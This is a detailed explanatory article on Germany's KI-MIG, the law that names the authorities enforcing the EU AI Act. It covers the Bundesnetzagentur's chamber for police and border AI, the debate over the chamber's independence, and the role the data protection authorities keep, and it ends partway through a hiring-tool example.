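# Who supervises AI in Germany: the Bundesnetzagentur and the data protection authorities under the KI-MIG

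## What does the KI-MIG do, and which authority supervises which AI systems?

The KI-MIG (KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz, roughly the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act) is the German law that names the authorities enforcing the European Union's AI Act. It has been in force since 29 July 2026. The law adds hardly any duties for companies, because those come from the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. Germany mainly had to decide who checks compliance. Parliament gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, and that role includes supervising the AI that federal bodies use in policing, border control, justice and elections. Germany's data protection authorities had argued that they should supervise these sensitive uses.

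### What the AI Act requires of member states

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires some systems, such as chatbots, to be recognisable as AI. Apart from these bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, like a medical device (Annex I), or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Those purposes include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and police work.

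National authorities do most of the enforcement. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, according to the German government's bill for the KI-MIG (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). Market surveillance, a term from product safety law, means checking systems that are already on sale or in use, and the authority can order corrections or a withdrawal. A notifying authority approves the testing bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. One market surveillance authority per country must also serve as the single contact point for the European Commission, other member states and the public.

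### The authorities involved

The Bundesnetzagentur in Bonn, led by Klaus Müller, regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. It has also been taking on responsibilities under EU digital laws. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, lists the AI Act, the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) independently supervises how federal bodies handle personal data. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider held the office while the law went through parliament. Germany's 16 federal states (Länder) have their own data protection authorities, which coordinate with the BfDI through the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), a body that publishes joint positions. The KI-MIG makes none of these authorities a market surveillance authority, but a Land may still designate its own data protection authority in that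 role for its public bodies.

### Who supervises what under § 2

The law assigns AI systems to supervisory authorities in § 2, through a default rule and a series of exceptions (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt [Federal Law Gazette], 2026).

| AI system | Supervisor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anything without a special rule | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(1) |
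| AI connected with products under the EU rules in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The federal or Länder authority that already supervises the product | § 2(2) |
| AI directly tied to a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, or whichever other financial supervisor is competent | § 2(3) and (4) |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | The chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(5) |
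| AI that public bodies of the Länder supply or use | Authorities named by Land law | § 2(6) |
| AI that federal tax authorities use in tax matters | Bundesnetzagentur, with the finance ministry's agreement | § 2(7) |
| AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Authorities named by Land law | § 2(8) |

Which authority supervises an AI system depends on its use as much as on the software. Ranking job applicants, for example, is a high-risk use under Annex III. If an insurer's personnel department uses a program to do this, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible, because ranking applicants is not a regulated financial activity. BaFin supervises the same insurer's model for pricing life insurance. If a city administration uses the applicant software, the authority named by its Land is responsible. A company operating in several of these fields can easily have more than one supervisor.

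The Bundesnetzagentur's default remit is broad. In a statement on the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) listed AI in worker management, critical infrastructure, education and radio equipment among its fields. However, § 2(6) removes a large share of AI in education from its remit, since most schools belong to the Länder.

BaFin's share of AI supervision covers 25 listed types of company, including banks, insurers, crypto service providers and pension funds. For institutions not on the list, the financial supervisor that already oversees them is responsible. This second rule doesn't apply to insurance brokers, mortgage brokers and some similar intermediaries, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises them.

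Article 74(8) of the AI Act sets special conditions for the authorities that supervise high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics used for those purposes. For these areas, the KI-MIG creates the KI-Marktüberwachungskammer (the chamber), which consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents. The chamber does not supervise systems used by Länder authorities, which include most of Germany's police forces and courts. The chamber is therefore responsible when the Federal Police uses a high-risk system, while a Land authority is responsible when a state police force uses the same product.

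When the Bundesnetzagentur believes that a federal tax authority is breaching the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline. If the ministry does not agree by then, it takes over responsibility for the case and so supervises an authority in its own portfolio. The same procedure applies to the Versorgungsanstalt des Bundes und der Länder, a pension institution for public employees.

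§ 3 applies the same logic as § 2(2) to notifying authorities. The authority that already approves testing bodies for a product also approves them for the AI in it. Biometric systems had no such authority, so the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) takes on the role until Germany names its market surveillance authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Coordination, powers and fines

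Because many authorities supervise AI, it matters that they interpret the AI Act the same way. The law sets up a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, the Koordinierungs- und Kompetenzzentrum (KoKIVO), which advises other authorities on difficult cases when they ask and works towards common answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. It can also convene a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities. The centre cannot issue instructions, so if a Land authority and the Bundesnetzagentur classify the same product differently, it can only try to persuade them to agree. The internet industry association eco (2026) criticised this lack of power when the law passed.

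Citizens can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office, set up under § 8, without knowing which authority is responsible. The office passes the complaint to the competent authority and tells the complainant where it went. If a complaint reaches the wrong market surveillance authority, that authority sends it back to the Bundesnetzagentur.

All market surveillance authorities have the same basic powers, which come from EU product safety law. They can demand documents, enter business premises during working hours and order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. They may carry out some inspections remotely through a programming interface, and may bring in outside technical help. They may not collect data from public bodies if doing so would conflict with the secrecy of classified material or the protection of sources, unless they need the data for their task in a specific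 case.

Article 99 of the AI Act provides for fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser breaches, such as withholding documents from an authority or failing to explain a high-risk system's decision to the person it affects. Under § 17, however, no authority may fine a public body, so the chamber and the Bundesnetzagentur have to rely on orders against bodies such as the Federal Police or a federal ministry.

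### How the law came about

The previous government produced a first draft in January 2025, but a federal election intervened. The new digital ministry, the BMDS (2025), published its own draft on 11 September 2025, after the EU deadline had passed. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, as the industry association Bitkom reported in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The government then designated the bill as especially urgent and sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments.

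The Bundestag held its first reading on 20 March and a hearing of experts on 23 March. The Bundesrat (2026) gave its first opinion on 27 March. The law includes at least one point raised at the hearing. In written evidence from the consumer side, Blinn (2026) objected that the bill defined the complaints system only by reference to the federal regulation on accessible IT. Blinn wanted the law to require a system that is easy to reach and use and lets people file precise, well-founded complaints. The digital committee later rewrote § 8 in almost those words.

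That committee voted on 10 June. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted in favour, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The committee's amendments did not change the basic division of responsibilities, but they added the federal-Länder committee, a non-public register for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and a duty on the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years.

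The Bundestag (2026) passed the amended bill the next day, 11 June. This time the Left joined the AfD and the Greens in voting against it, according to heise's *Bundestag passes AI law*. Opposition motions to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces and to create a mandatory transparency register failed that evening.

The Bundesrat's digital committee recommended calling the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate over disputed laws, to rewrite the KI-MIG from the ground up. According to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the committee objected that the law left too much supervision to the Länder. It feared a patchwork of state authorities competing for scarce specialists and wanted supervision at federal level. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call for mediation, which cleared the way for the law. Niedersachsen (2026), the government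 of Lower Saxony, recorded that it abstained, which counted as a no because the Bundesrat needs a majority of all its votes to act. The law is dated 22 July, appeared in the gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day, four days short of a year after the EU deadline.

### Staff and money

In its bill, the Bundesregierung calculated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts for its work under the AI Act, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support functions. It estimated staff costs, including overheads, at about €6.2 million a year. The bill also lists running costs of €6.3 million a year, mainly for IT, a testing environment for new AI systems and a link to the EU database, plus a one-time cost of €3 million. The BfDI's additional costs come to about €1 million a year.

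The government assigned €33.1 million of the roughly €49 million in yearly administrative costs to the Länder and their municipalities, and €15.9 million to the federation.

These figures describe a need, not approved funding, and the bill left the details to later budget negotiations. On 1 January 2026 the agency had 34.18 full-time equivalents working on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag. The specialist need for the AI Act alone is about as large as that entire group. In late August, four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, and called the gap between current staffing and the calculated need huge. Moraht's finding covers several digital laws, so it does not show how many people the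 AI work is missing, but it makes it doubtful that the 43 posts will be created soon.

Understaffing could matter most where an authority's failure to respond has legal consequences. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved under § 14.

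### What the authorities can enforce now

The AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the KI-MIG has given Germany authorities that can enforce them. Transparency duties for certain AI systems and AI-generated content followed on 2 August 2026, when authorities also gained the power to check compliance and penalise violations, according to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

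Most of the duties for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 with its resolution on the *Vereinfachung der Umsetzung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June, according to the Rat der Europäischen Union's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026).

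The delay affects the chamber most, because § 2(5) makes it responsible only for high-risk systems, and it has few substantive duties to enforce until December 2027. The wording is awkward for prohibited systems. If a federal police body used one today, the case would appear to fall under the default rule in § 2(1), and so go to the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary administration instead of the chamber.

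So far the agency's visible work as AI supervisor has been mostly advice. Its AI Service Desk, which predates the law, offers companies and authorities an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level, guidance on EU codes and help with training staff. The Bundesnetzagentur has also announced a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which smaller companies in particular can develop and test AI systems with the regulator's help. As of early December 2026, no order or fine under the new law is publicly known. The chamber must submit its first annual report, covering 2026, to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027.

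## Does a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur meet the AI Act's demand for independence?

The AI Act very probably allows Germany to choose an authority other than the data protection authorities to supervise AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. It is much less certain that the chamber is independent enough to be that authority. Nobody may give the chamber instructions, but its three members also run an agency that works under ministerial supervision, and the KI-MIG gives the chamber no budget of its own.

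### What Article 74(8) requires

Article 74(8) refers to four points of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 1, biometrics, includes software that identifies people by their faces in video footage. It falls under Article 74(8) only where the system serves law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy. Points 6, 7 and 8 fall under it entirely:

- Point 6 (law enforcement) includes tools that assess how reliable evidence is or how likely a person is to reoffend.
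- Point 7 (migration, asylum and border control) includes tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications.
- Point 8 (justice and democratic processes) includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, and systems meant to influence how people vote.

The chamber's work therefore isn't limited to public bodies. It also supervises the companies that build such systems.

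A member state can give this work to its data protection supervisors or to any other authority designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice. In both cases, supervision must not affect the independence of the courts.

### The data protection authorities' claim

The data protection authorities argued that Germany did not really have this choice. They read "any other authority" narrowly in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), dated 10 October. They took the phrase to be for countries where a separate, fully independent body already supervises police data under the Law Enforcement Directive, and which should be able to keep using that body and its experience. In Germany, the data protection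 authorities do this work themselves.

Their main evidence is recital 159 in the AI Act's preamble. According to the recital, limits on a market surveillance authority's access to sensitive operational data should not affect its powers under the Law Enforcement Directive. Only an authority that already supervises police data has such powers. The Datenschutzkonferenz added that the EU's lawmakers were able to agree on exceptions for police use of live biometric identification only because suitable supervision was guaranteed.

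This reading of the law is not very convincing. Article 74(8) already names the supervisors competent under the Law Enforcement Directive as part of the data protection option. If "any other authority" meant only them, the phrase would add nothing. Recital 159 also mentions national data protection authorities separately, which suggests that they and the market surveillance authorities can be different bodies. In any case, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The DSK itself described giving the work to data protection authorities as a possibility that the draft had wrongly passed over.

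The Datenschutzkonferenz's complaint about duplicate supervision is stronger. The data protection authorities remain responsible for personal data in the same systems, so the KI-MIG adds a second supervisor. If the Federal Police use facial recognition software, for example, the BfDI can examine whether they may process the images, while the chamber examines whether the software meets the AI Act's standards for accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A single authority could have done both in one inspection. The government had said it wanted to use existing structures and avoid duplicate ones, and the Datenschutzkonferenz argued that the draft did not achieve this.

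### Why the government passed over the BfDI

The Bundesregierung considered the BfDI as an alternative but rejected it in the reasons for its bill. It expected dividing supervision among several authorities to blur responsibilities and leave companies and administrations with different contacts. It also feared that the authorities would interpret the AI Act differently, because data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. It expected a shortage of AI specialists, with the authorities competing for them as each built up its own expertise.

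The shortage of specialists is probably the best of these reasons, because the Bundesnetzagentur has so few people for this work. The argument about blurred responsibilities can also be made against the chamber. If the BfDI supervised police AI, responsibility would be divided by field of use, for example between police software and recruitment software. Under the current arrangement, the chamber shares responsibility with a data protection authority for every police system that processes personal data. The chamber also cannot ensure a uniform interpretation on its own, since Länder authorities supervise the state police forces.

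The Bundesnetzagentur and the data protection authorities each have part of the experience the job needs. The Bundesnetzagentur grew out of the regulator that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 created for telecoms and post (Gärditz 2010, *Die Bundesnetzagentur*). It checks products such as radio equipment and knows how to test them and take them off the market. The Datenschutzkonferenz replied that data protection authorities already have experience of supervising these sensitive fields. A supervisor of police AI needs both kinds of knowledge, so the BfDI's lack of product experience is at least as much a reason to hire engineers as a reason to exclude it.

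These efficiency arguments explain why the government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, but they are irrelevant to whether the chamber satisfies the Law Enforcement Directive.

### How the chamber works

The Bundesregierung considered making the whole Bundesnetzagentur independent or setting up an independent department within it. It settled on a chamber modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory cases. It explained this choice as a balance between legal requirements and practical feasibility, which is odd because Article 74(8) contains no exception for feasibility.

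Klaus Müller chairs the chamber. The two vice-presidents are Barbie Kornelia Haller and Daniela Brönstrup, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *President and Vice Presidents*. The three decide by simple majority, and Müller has the casting vote in a tie, which can happen only if a member is absent or abstains. The chamber is responsible for the whole procedure and can open cases on its own initiative. It has a support office and uses the agency's staff and equipment. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it.

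The table compares these rules with the conditions in the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 41 of the directive requires an independent public authority, and Articles 42 to 44 set out the detailed conditions.

| Condition | Rule for the chamber | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No direct or indirect outside influence, no instructions (Art. 42(1) and (2)) | § 4(3) of the KI-MIG uses nearly the same words | On paper |
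| No incompatible activities or occupations (Art. 42(3)) | The agency's appointment statute has rules on this | Yes for outside jobs, less clear for the members' other work at the agency |
| Sufficient staff, technology, money and premises (Art. 42(4)) | The chamber may use the agency's resources | Depends on the agency's funding |
| Own staff, whom the authority chooses and its members alone direct (Art. 42(5)) | Borrowed staff, under the members' sole direction while they work for the chamber | Partly |
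| Separate, public annual budget (Art. 42(6)) | No rule in the KI-MIG | Doubtful |
| Transparent appointment by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body (Art. 43(1)) | The Federal President appoints the members to their posts at the agency | Probably |
| Relevant qualifications, particularly in data protection (Art. 43(2)) | No rule in the KI-MIG | Doubtful |
| Dismissal only for serious misconduct or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job (Art. 43(4)) | No rule in the KI-MIG | Open |
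| Term of at least four years, set by law (Art. 44(1)) | The appointment statute regulates terms of office | Probably |

### Is freedom from instructions enough?

The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "complete independence" strictly, first in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), which Germany lost in 2010. The Länder had placed the authorities that supervised data protection in private companies under state oversight. Germany argued that these authorities only needed to be independent of the companies they supervised. The Court held that the state must not influence their decisions either, directly or indirectly. The mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach, because supervisors might adjust their decisions in advance to please the government.

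The Court also addressed the objection that such independence is undemocratic. It accepted that parliament or the government may appoint a supervisor's leadership, and that the law may require the supervisor to report to parliament. The chamber's yearly report to the Bundestag fits well with that ruling, and the Bundesregierung justified it as a democratic check on a body that takes no instructions.

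*Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), decided in 2012, poses a greater problem for the chamber. Austrian law already freed the members of the country's data protection commission from instructions, which the Court found necessary but not sufficient for independence. The official who managed the commission's daily business was still subject to a superior's supervision, and the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. The Chancellor also had an unconditional right to information about the commission's work.

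The double role of the chamber's members creates a similar problem. In the section on costs, the Bundesregierung notes that the digital ministry, the BMDS, has subject-matter supervision over the part of the agency that needs the new AI posts. Such supervision normally includes the power to give instructions. The same three people may therefore have to follow the ministry's position on recruitment software and ignore it on police software. Even without an instruction, a president who depends on the ministry for the rest of the agency's work has reasons to avoid a conflict with the government over the Federal Police.

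The agency's advisory work could also conflict with the chamber's role. Under § 12, public bodies can ask the Bundesnetzagentur whether a particular system counts as high-risk. The responsible ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and provide the necessary money and posts. So the agency could advise the Federal Police at the interior ministry's expense, and its leadership, sitting as the chamber, could later have to decide whether that advice was right.

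The government can reasonably distinguish the Austrian case, because the Chancellery was itself one of the bodies that the Austrian commission supervised, whereas the chamber sits in a regulator and not in the interior ministry. The government also argued that "authority" is a broad term, and that placing the chamber inside an existing body does no harm as long as instructions and supervision are impossible. However, § 4(3) mentions only instructions and influence, not supervision. A court could read its words "completely independent" as excluding ministerial supervision too, but the Bundestag could have settled the point by excluding it explicitly.

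### Staff, budget and appointments

The staffing rule is better than it first looks. The chamber's employees return to other work at the agency, so their careers depend on its leaders, but those leaders make up the chamber. An outside superior therefore has less influence over the employees than the Chancellery had over the Austrian staff. The chamber does have to share a small group of specialists with the rest of the agency, which is a practical difficulty.

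The budget is a clearer weakness. The Bundesregierung planned to pay for the agency's extra AI work from the BMDS's section of the federal budget, but the Law Enforcement Directive expressly requires a separate annual budget. In the Austrian case, the Court did not object to a supervisor whose money came through a ministry's budget, but that case was about the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The separate budget can be part of the overall state budget, so the Bundestag could create a budget item for the chamber without changing the KI-MIG.

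Appointment is less of a problem. The agency's advisory council, made up of members of the Bundestag and representatives of the Länder, can propose candidates. The federal government makes the final choice, and the Federal President appoints the person chosen. This can produce a leadership close to the ministries. Brönstrup, for example, worked in the economics ministry for 20 years and headed its department for digital and innovation policy before joining the agency, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. But the directive allows governments to appoint supervisors, so this background does not breach it.

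The KI-MIG is harder to defend on qualifications. The directive asks for expertise in data protection in particular. The KI-MIG requires neither that nor expertise in AI, which an AI supervisor arguably needs instead. Whoever holds one of the agency's three top posts automatically sits in the chamber. The agency introduced Brönstrup as a telecoms expert, which makes sense for a network regulator.

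Protection against dismissal may matter most, because a supervisor who fears early removal may give in to the government. In 2014, the Court ruled in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) that Hungary had breached EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The Bundesregierung wrote that the agency's appointment statute regulates appointments, terms, reappointment, selection and incompatible activities, but did not mention removal. If the statute allows dismissal on wider grounds than the directive does, the chamber fails one of the central conditions for independence.

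### The Bundesrat's warning

In point 10 of its first opinion on the bill, the Bundesrat considered that a chamber made up of members of the Bundesnetzagentur might not meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44. It asked the government to examine whether the chamber could be set up in line with those articles and with the involvement of the data protection authorities. The aim was to avoid infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice.

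The Bundesregierung (2026) replied in one paragraph that it had already examined the question comprehensively, that its solution did not violate EU law and that the chamber met the requirements. It did not address each condition separately. The bill's explanatory memorandum is more detailed but does not explain how the chamber satisfies the rules on a separate budget, data protection expertise or dismissal. The Bundestag later passed § 4 without changing its wording.

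Like the Commission, a company that receives an order from the chamber could bring the question to court. It could argue before a German court that Germany never validly designated the chamber, and the judges could refer the point to the Court of Justice.

### Limits on supervising the police

Certain biometric systems need an outside assessment before they go into use. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities want to use such a system, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority the testing body. The Bundesregierung concluded that the Bundesnetzagentur takes on this role without needing separate approval. The agency would then assess a system that the chamber later supervises. This overlap comes from the AI Act, so it would also have existed if the BfDI had been the supervisor.

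The chamber can review less once the police use a system. Under § 4(5), it does not review whether an individual deployment met the AI Act's requirements for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). This exclusion covers both live identification in public places and later searches of recorded footage for a suspect. Courts can already review these cases, and the Bundesregierung wanted to avoid contradictory decisions. For searches of recorded footage, the chamber checks whether the police documented the use, but not whether it was lawful.

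If the Federal Police search station footage for a suspect, the chamber can examine whether the software is accurate enough and whether the required records exist. But it cannot decide whether the police should have run the search, even if the records suggest that officers often use reliable software without sufficient grounds. The Bundesregierung says that market surveillance powers in general do not allow an authority to intervene in the official acts of the bodies it supervises.

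Before the chamber acts against a federal body, § 9(3) requires it to inform the authority that oversees that body and allow it a reasonable period to comment. For the Federal Police, that authority is the interior ministry. Supervisors can normally skip this step in urgent cases, but not when the body concerned is a law enforcement authority. Even if a police system were causing immediate harm, the chamber would have to hear the ministry first. The Federal Data Protection Act has a similar hearing rule for the BfDI, so the hearing itself is not unusual. The lack of an urgency exception for law enforcement is harder to justify. The ministry has no veto, however, and the chamber could set a very short deadline.

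Secrecy rules also restrict the chamber's access. Under § 11(5), it can obtain data protected by source confidentiality or classification only in individual cases. As an example of such a case, the Bundesregierung cites concrete signs of an especially serious breach, which is a high bar. The wording of the law sets a lower one, requiring only that the data be necessary. Recital 159 of the AI Act also supports broad access, saying that supervisors of biometric systems in these fields should be able to obtain all the personal data that the systems process. How much the chamber sees will depend on which reading prevails when a police authority refuses to hand over its files.

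The ban on fining public bodies is easier to defend legally, because Article 99 of the AI Act leaves that decision to the member states. But it leads to unequal treatment. If a company sells the Federal Police a system that breaches the AI Act, the chamber can fine the company, but it cannot fine the Federal Police for breaching their own duties when they use the system.

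## What say do the data protection authorities keep?

The data protection authorities keep every power they had before the KI-MIG, because the AI Act does not affect EU data protection law or its supervisors. They have much less say in proceedings under the AI Act itself. A market surveillance authority must involve them when a case concerns their remit, but the KI-MIG does not oblige it to follow their view. However, EU case law can bind the Bundesnetzagentur to a decision that a data protection authority has already made.

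### Where the two laws overlap

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines whether and how far an organisation may process personal data, while the AI Act sets product safety requirements. An AI system can meet one set of rules and breach the other. A credit scoring model, for example, may be accurate and well documented even though the bank had no right to use the training data.

However, market surveillance authorities can't always avoid data protection questions in their own cases. The provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data has to declare that the system complies with the GDPR, so an authority that checks the declaration soon has to consider data protection. Such questions can also arise under Article 79, the procedure for AI systems that pose a risk, because it covers risks to fundamental rights, including data protection. Under Article 82, an authority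 can order measures against a high-risk system that meets all the AI Act's requirements but still endangers people's rights.

The AI Act gives a role to national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the data protection authorities see themselves as such bodies. These bodies can obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The market surveillance authority must cooperate with them when it finds a risk to fundamental rights, and must consult them before it acts under Article 82. These rules apply directly, so the Bundestag could add to them but not remove them.

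### What the Court of Justice requires

The leading case on overlapping authorities is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice decided on 4 July 2023. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had prohibited Facebook from combining data about its users from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts unless they consented. The Bundeskartellamt treated the practice as an abuse of market power, partly because it considered the practice a breach of the GDPR. The Court had to decide whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR, which has its own supervisors.

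The Court held that a competition authority may make such a finding if it needs it for its own case. The authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.

If there is no such ruling, or its scope is unclear, the competition authority must consult the data protection authority and find out whether it should wait for a decision. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it doesn't answer, or has no objection, the competition authority can carry on. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities before its decision, and they had not objected.

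The judgment concerns competition law, but it very probably applies to AI supervision too. As the Datenschutzkonferenz pointed out, it rests on the principle of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the EU Treaty, which isn't limited to competition authorities.

How much it binds the Bundesnetzagentur is less clear. The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), written for the Bundestag's hearing on the bill, argues from the judgment that the data protection authorities have a very strong position, and calls their assessment decisive for avoiding contradictory decisions. That is right where they have already made a formal decision. But the Court did not say that an authority consulting them must adopt an opinion they give during the consultation. A data protection authority also cannot block a case by staying silent.

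### From a final say to binding guidelines

When the Datenschutzkonferenz commented on the ministry's draft in October 2025, the paragraph on cooperation with data protection authorities, § 9(4), was still blank. It wanted a clear rule that the competent data protection authority gives the final answer on data protection questions, and that this answer binds the Bundesnetzagentur and other authorities. This would have gone beyond the judgment by making the answer binding even where the data protection authority had not already made a decision.

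Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a member of the Datenschutzkonferenz as BfDI, asked for less in the statement of 20 March 2026. She noted that the bill gave the Article 74(8) areas to the Bundesnetzagentur, but did not repeat the demand to give them to the data protection authorities. The cabinet had already adopted the bill, so she may have seen little chance of changing this. Her proposals would have worked whichever authority supervised police AI.

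The BfDI wanted the law to spell out how the authorities work together under Articles 79 and 82. She proposed that the data protection authorities write binding guidelines for the market surveillance authorities and keep them up to date. A market surveillance authority could then handle a simple data protection question itself, without a separate procedure. In complex cases that the guidelines did not cover, it would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account. The authorities could use what they learned from these cases to improve the guidelines.

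For complex cases, this is weaker than what the Datenschutzkonferenz asked for, because an authority can take an assessment into account and still decide differently. For routine cases, the two proposals are similar, since whoever writes binding guidelines largely determines the outcome. The guidelines would probably also have been quicker, because the Bundesnetzagentur would not have had to wait for an answer in every case.

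The guidelines would have created two problems of their own. The federal and Länder authorities would have had to agree on a common text and revise it as the technology changed. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone, so guidelines from the BfDI might also have conflicted with its independence. The second problem seems solvable, because the guidelines would have covered only data protection law and the Court already requires other authorities to respect data protection decisions.

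Specht-Riemenschneider and Klaus Müller were among the ten experts at the hearing on 23 March. The Bundestag's committee report refers to the video recording instead of summarising their testimony. The coalition's amendments after the hearing did not change § 9, and the Greens complained that the amendments hardly took up the experts' advice.

The Greens included two of her requests in a motion. They repeated her wording on binding guidelines almost exactly, and they asked for clarity about who is responsible for Article 10(5), the AI Act's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted the motion down in the digital committee, while the Left voted with the Greens. The vote is weak evidence of what the majority thought of the guidelines, because the motion contained 21 demands, including a ban on AI-based biometric identification in public spaces. As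 a motion for a resolution, it would not have changed the law even if it had passed.

### What the KI-MIG gives them

Under § 9(4), market surveillance authorities must involve the federal and Länder data protection authorities when a case concerns their remit. This duty also applies to the chamber, whose police cases will almost always include personal data. The law does not define involvement, which could mean anything from a joint examination to an email shortly before the decision. The paragraph also sets no deadline and contains no rule for disagreements between the two authorities.

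If a specific case concerns several authorities, § 9(2) requires them to tell each other which measures they intend to take and to share the findings that the others need for their work under the AI Act. A data protection authority should therefore learn of a planned order in time to object.

Under § 9(5), the authorities may also exchange personal data and trade secrets, but only where strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act and the KI-MIG, which excludes tasks under the GDPR. A data protection authority would therefore have difficulty relying on § 9(5) to obtain the Bundesnetzagentur's files for a purely GDPR investigation. It can still use what it has properly received in its own proceedings and demand records directly from the company.

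The Bundestag was more specific about other authorities, such as the finance ministry in tax cases. Under § 10(2), the Bundesnetzagentur must also work with the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act to draw up joint criteria for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Joint criteria for data protection would have come close to Specht-Riemenschneider's guidelines, and the Bundesnetzagentur would still have helped write the criteria.

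The federal government expects cooperation to take a lot of work. Its bill allows for 7,360 working hours a year at the BfDI, or between four and five full-time posts, at a cost of almost €500,000. The work includes assessing findings about the AI market from a data protection perspective and discussing them regularly with the other authorities. However, the cost estimate doesn't give the BfDI a right to be heard at a particular stage.

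### Sandboxes

The data protection authorities have their clearest role in the regulatory sandboxes. Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the AI system serves an important public interest, such as better disease detection. Under § 13(2) of the KI-MIG, the competent data protection authority assesses whether a project meets the conditions. According to the BfDI, the bill's explanatory memorandum also gives the data protection authorities the final say on the data protection guide for sandboxes.

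The data protection authorities wanted to run sandboxes too. The Datenschutzkonferenz feared that the draft would reserve official AI sandboxes for a small group of authorities. Official status matters to companies because the AI Act protects participants from fines if they follow the supervisors' guidance in good faith. Participants also receive a final report that can help them show compliance.

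The KI-MIG does not include the explicit right that was requested. § 13(1) allows for sandboxes run by other competent national authorities, but the KI-MIG does not make the data protection authorities competent in this sense. If a Land names its data protection authority as market surveillance authority for its public bodies, that authority could probably run an official sandbox.

Here too, Specht-Riemenschneider asked for less, namely that the law leave the data protection authorities free to run sandboxes in a broader sense, as places to test new uses of data and settle legal questions early. The BfDI already does this in its ReguLab and pointed to projects by the French, Norwegian and British authorities. The KI-MIG does not prevent such projects, but companies that take part do not get the AI Act's protection from fines.

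### Example: a hiring tool that uses health data

Suppose that in 2028, when the rules for high-risk systems apply, a software company in Munich sells a program that ranks job applicants. A retailer in Hamburg uses it. The software company suspects that the program gives lower scores to people with long gaps in their CVs, many of whom had been ill. To measure and correct this bias, the company has to know which people in its test data had been ill, so it processes health data.

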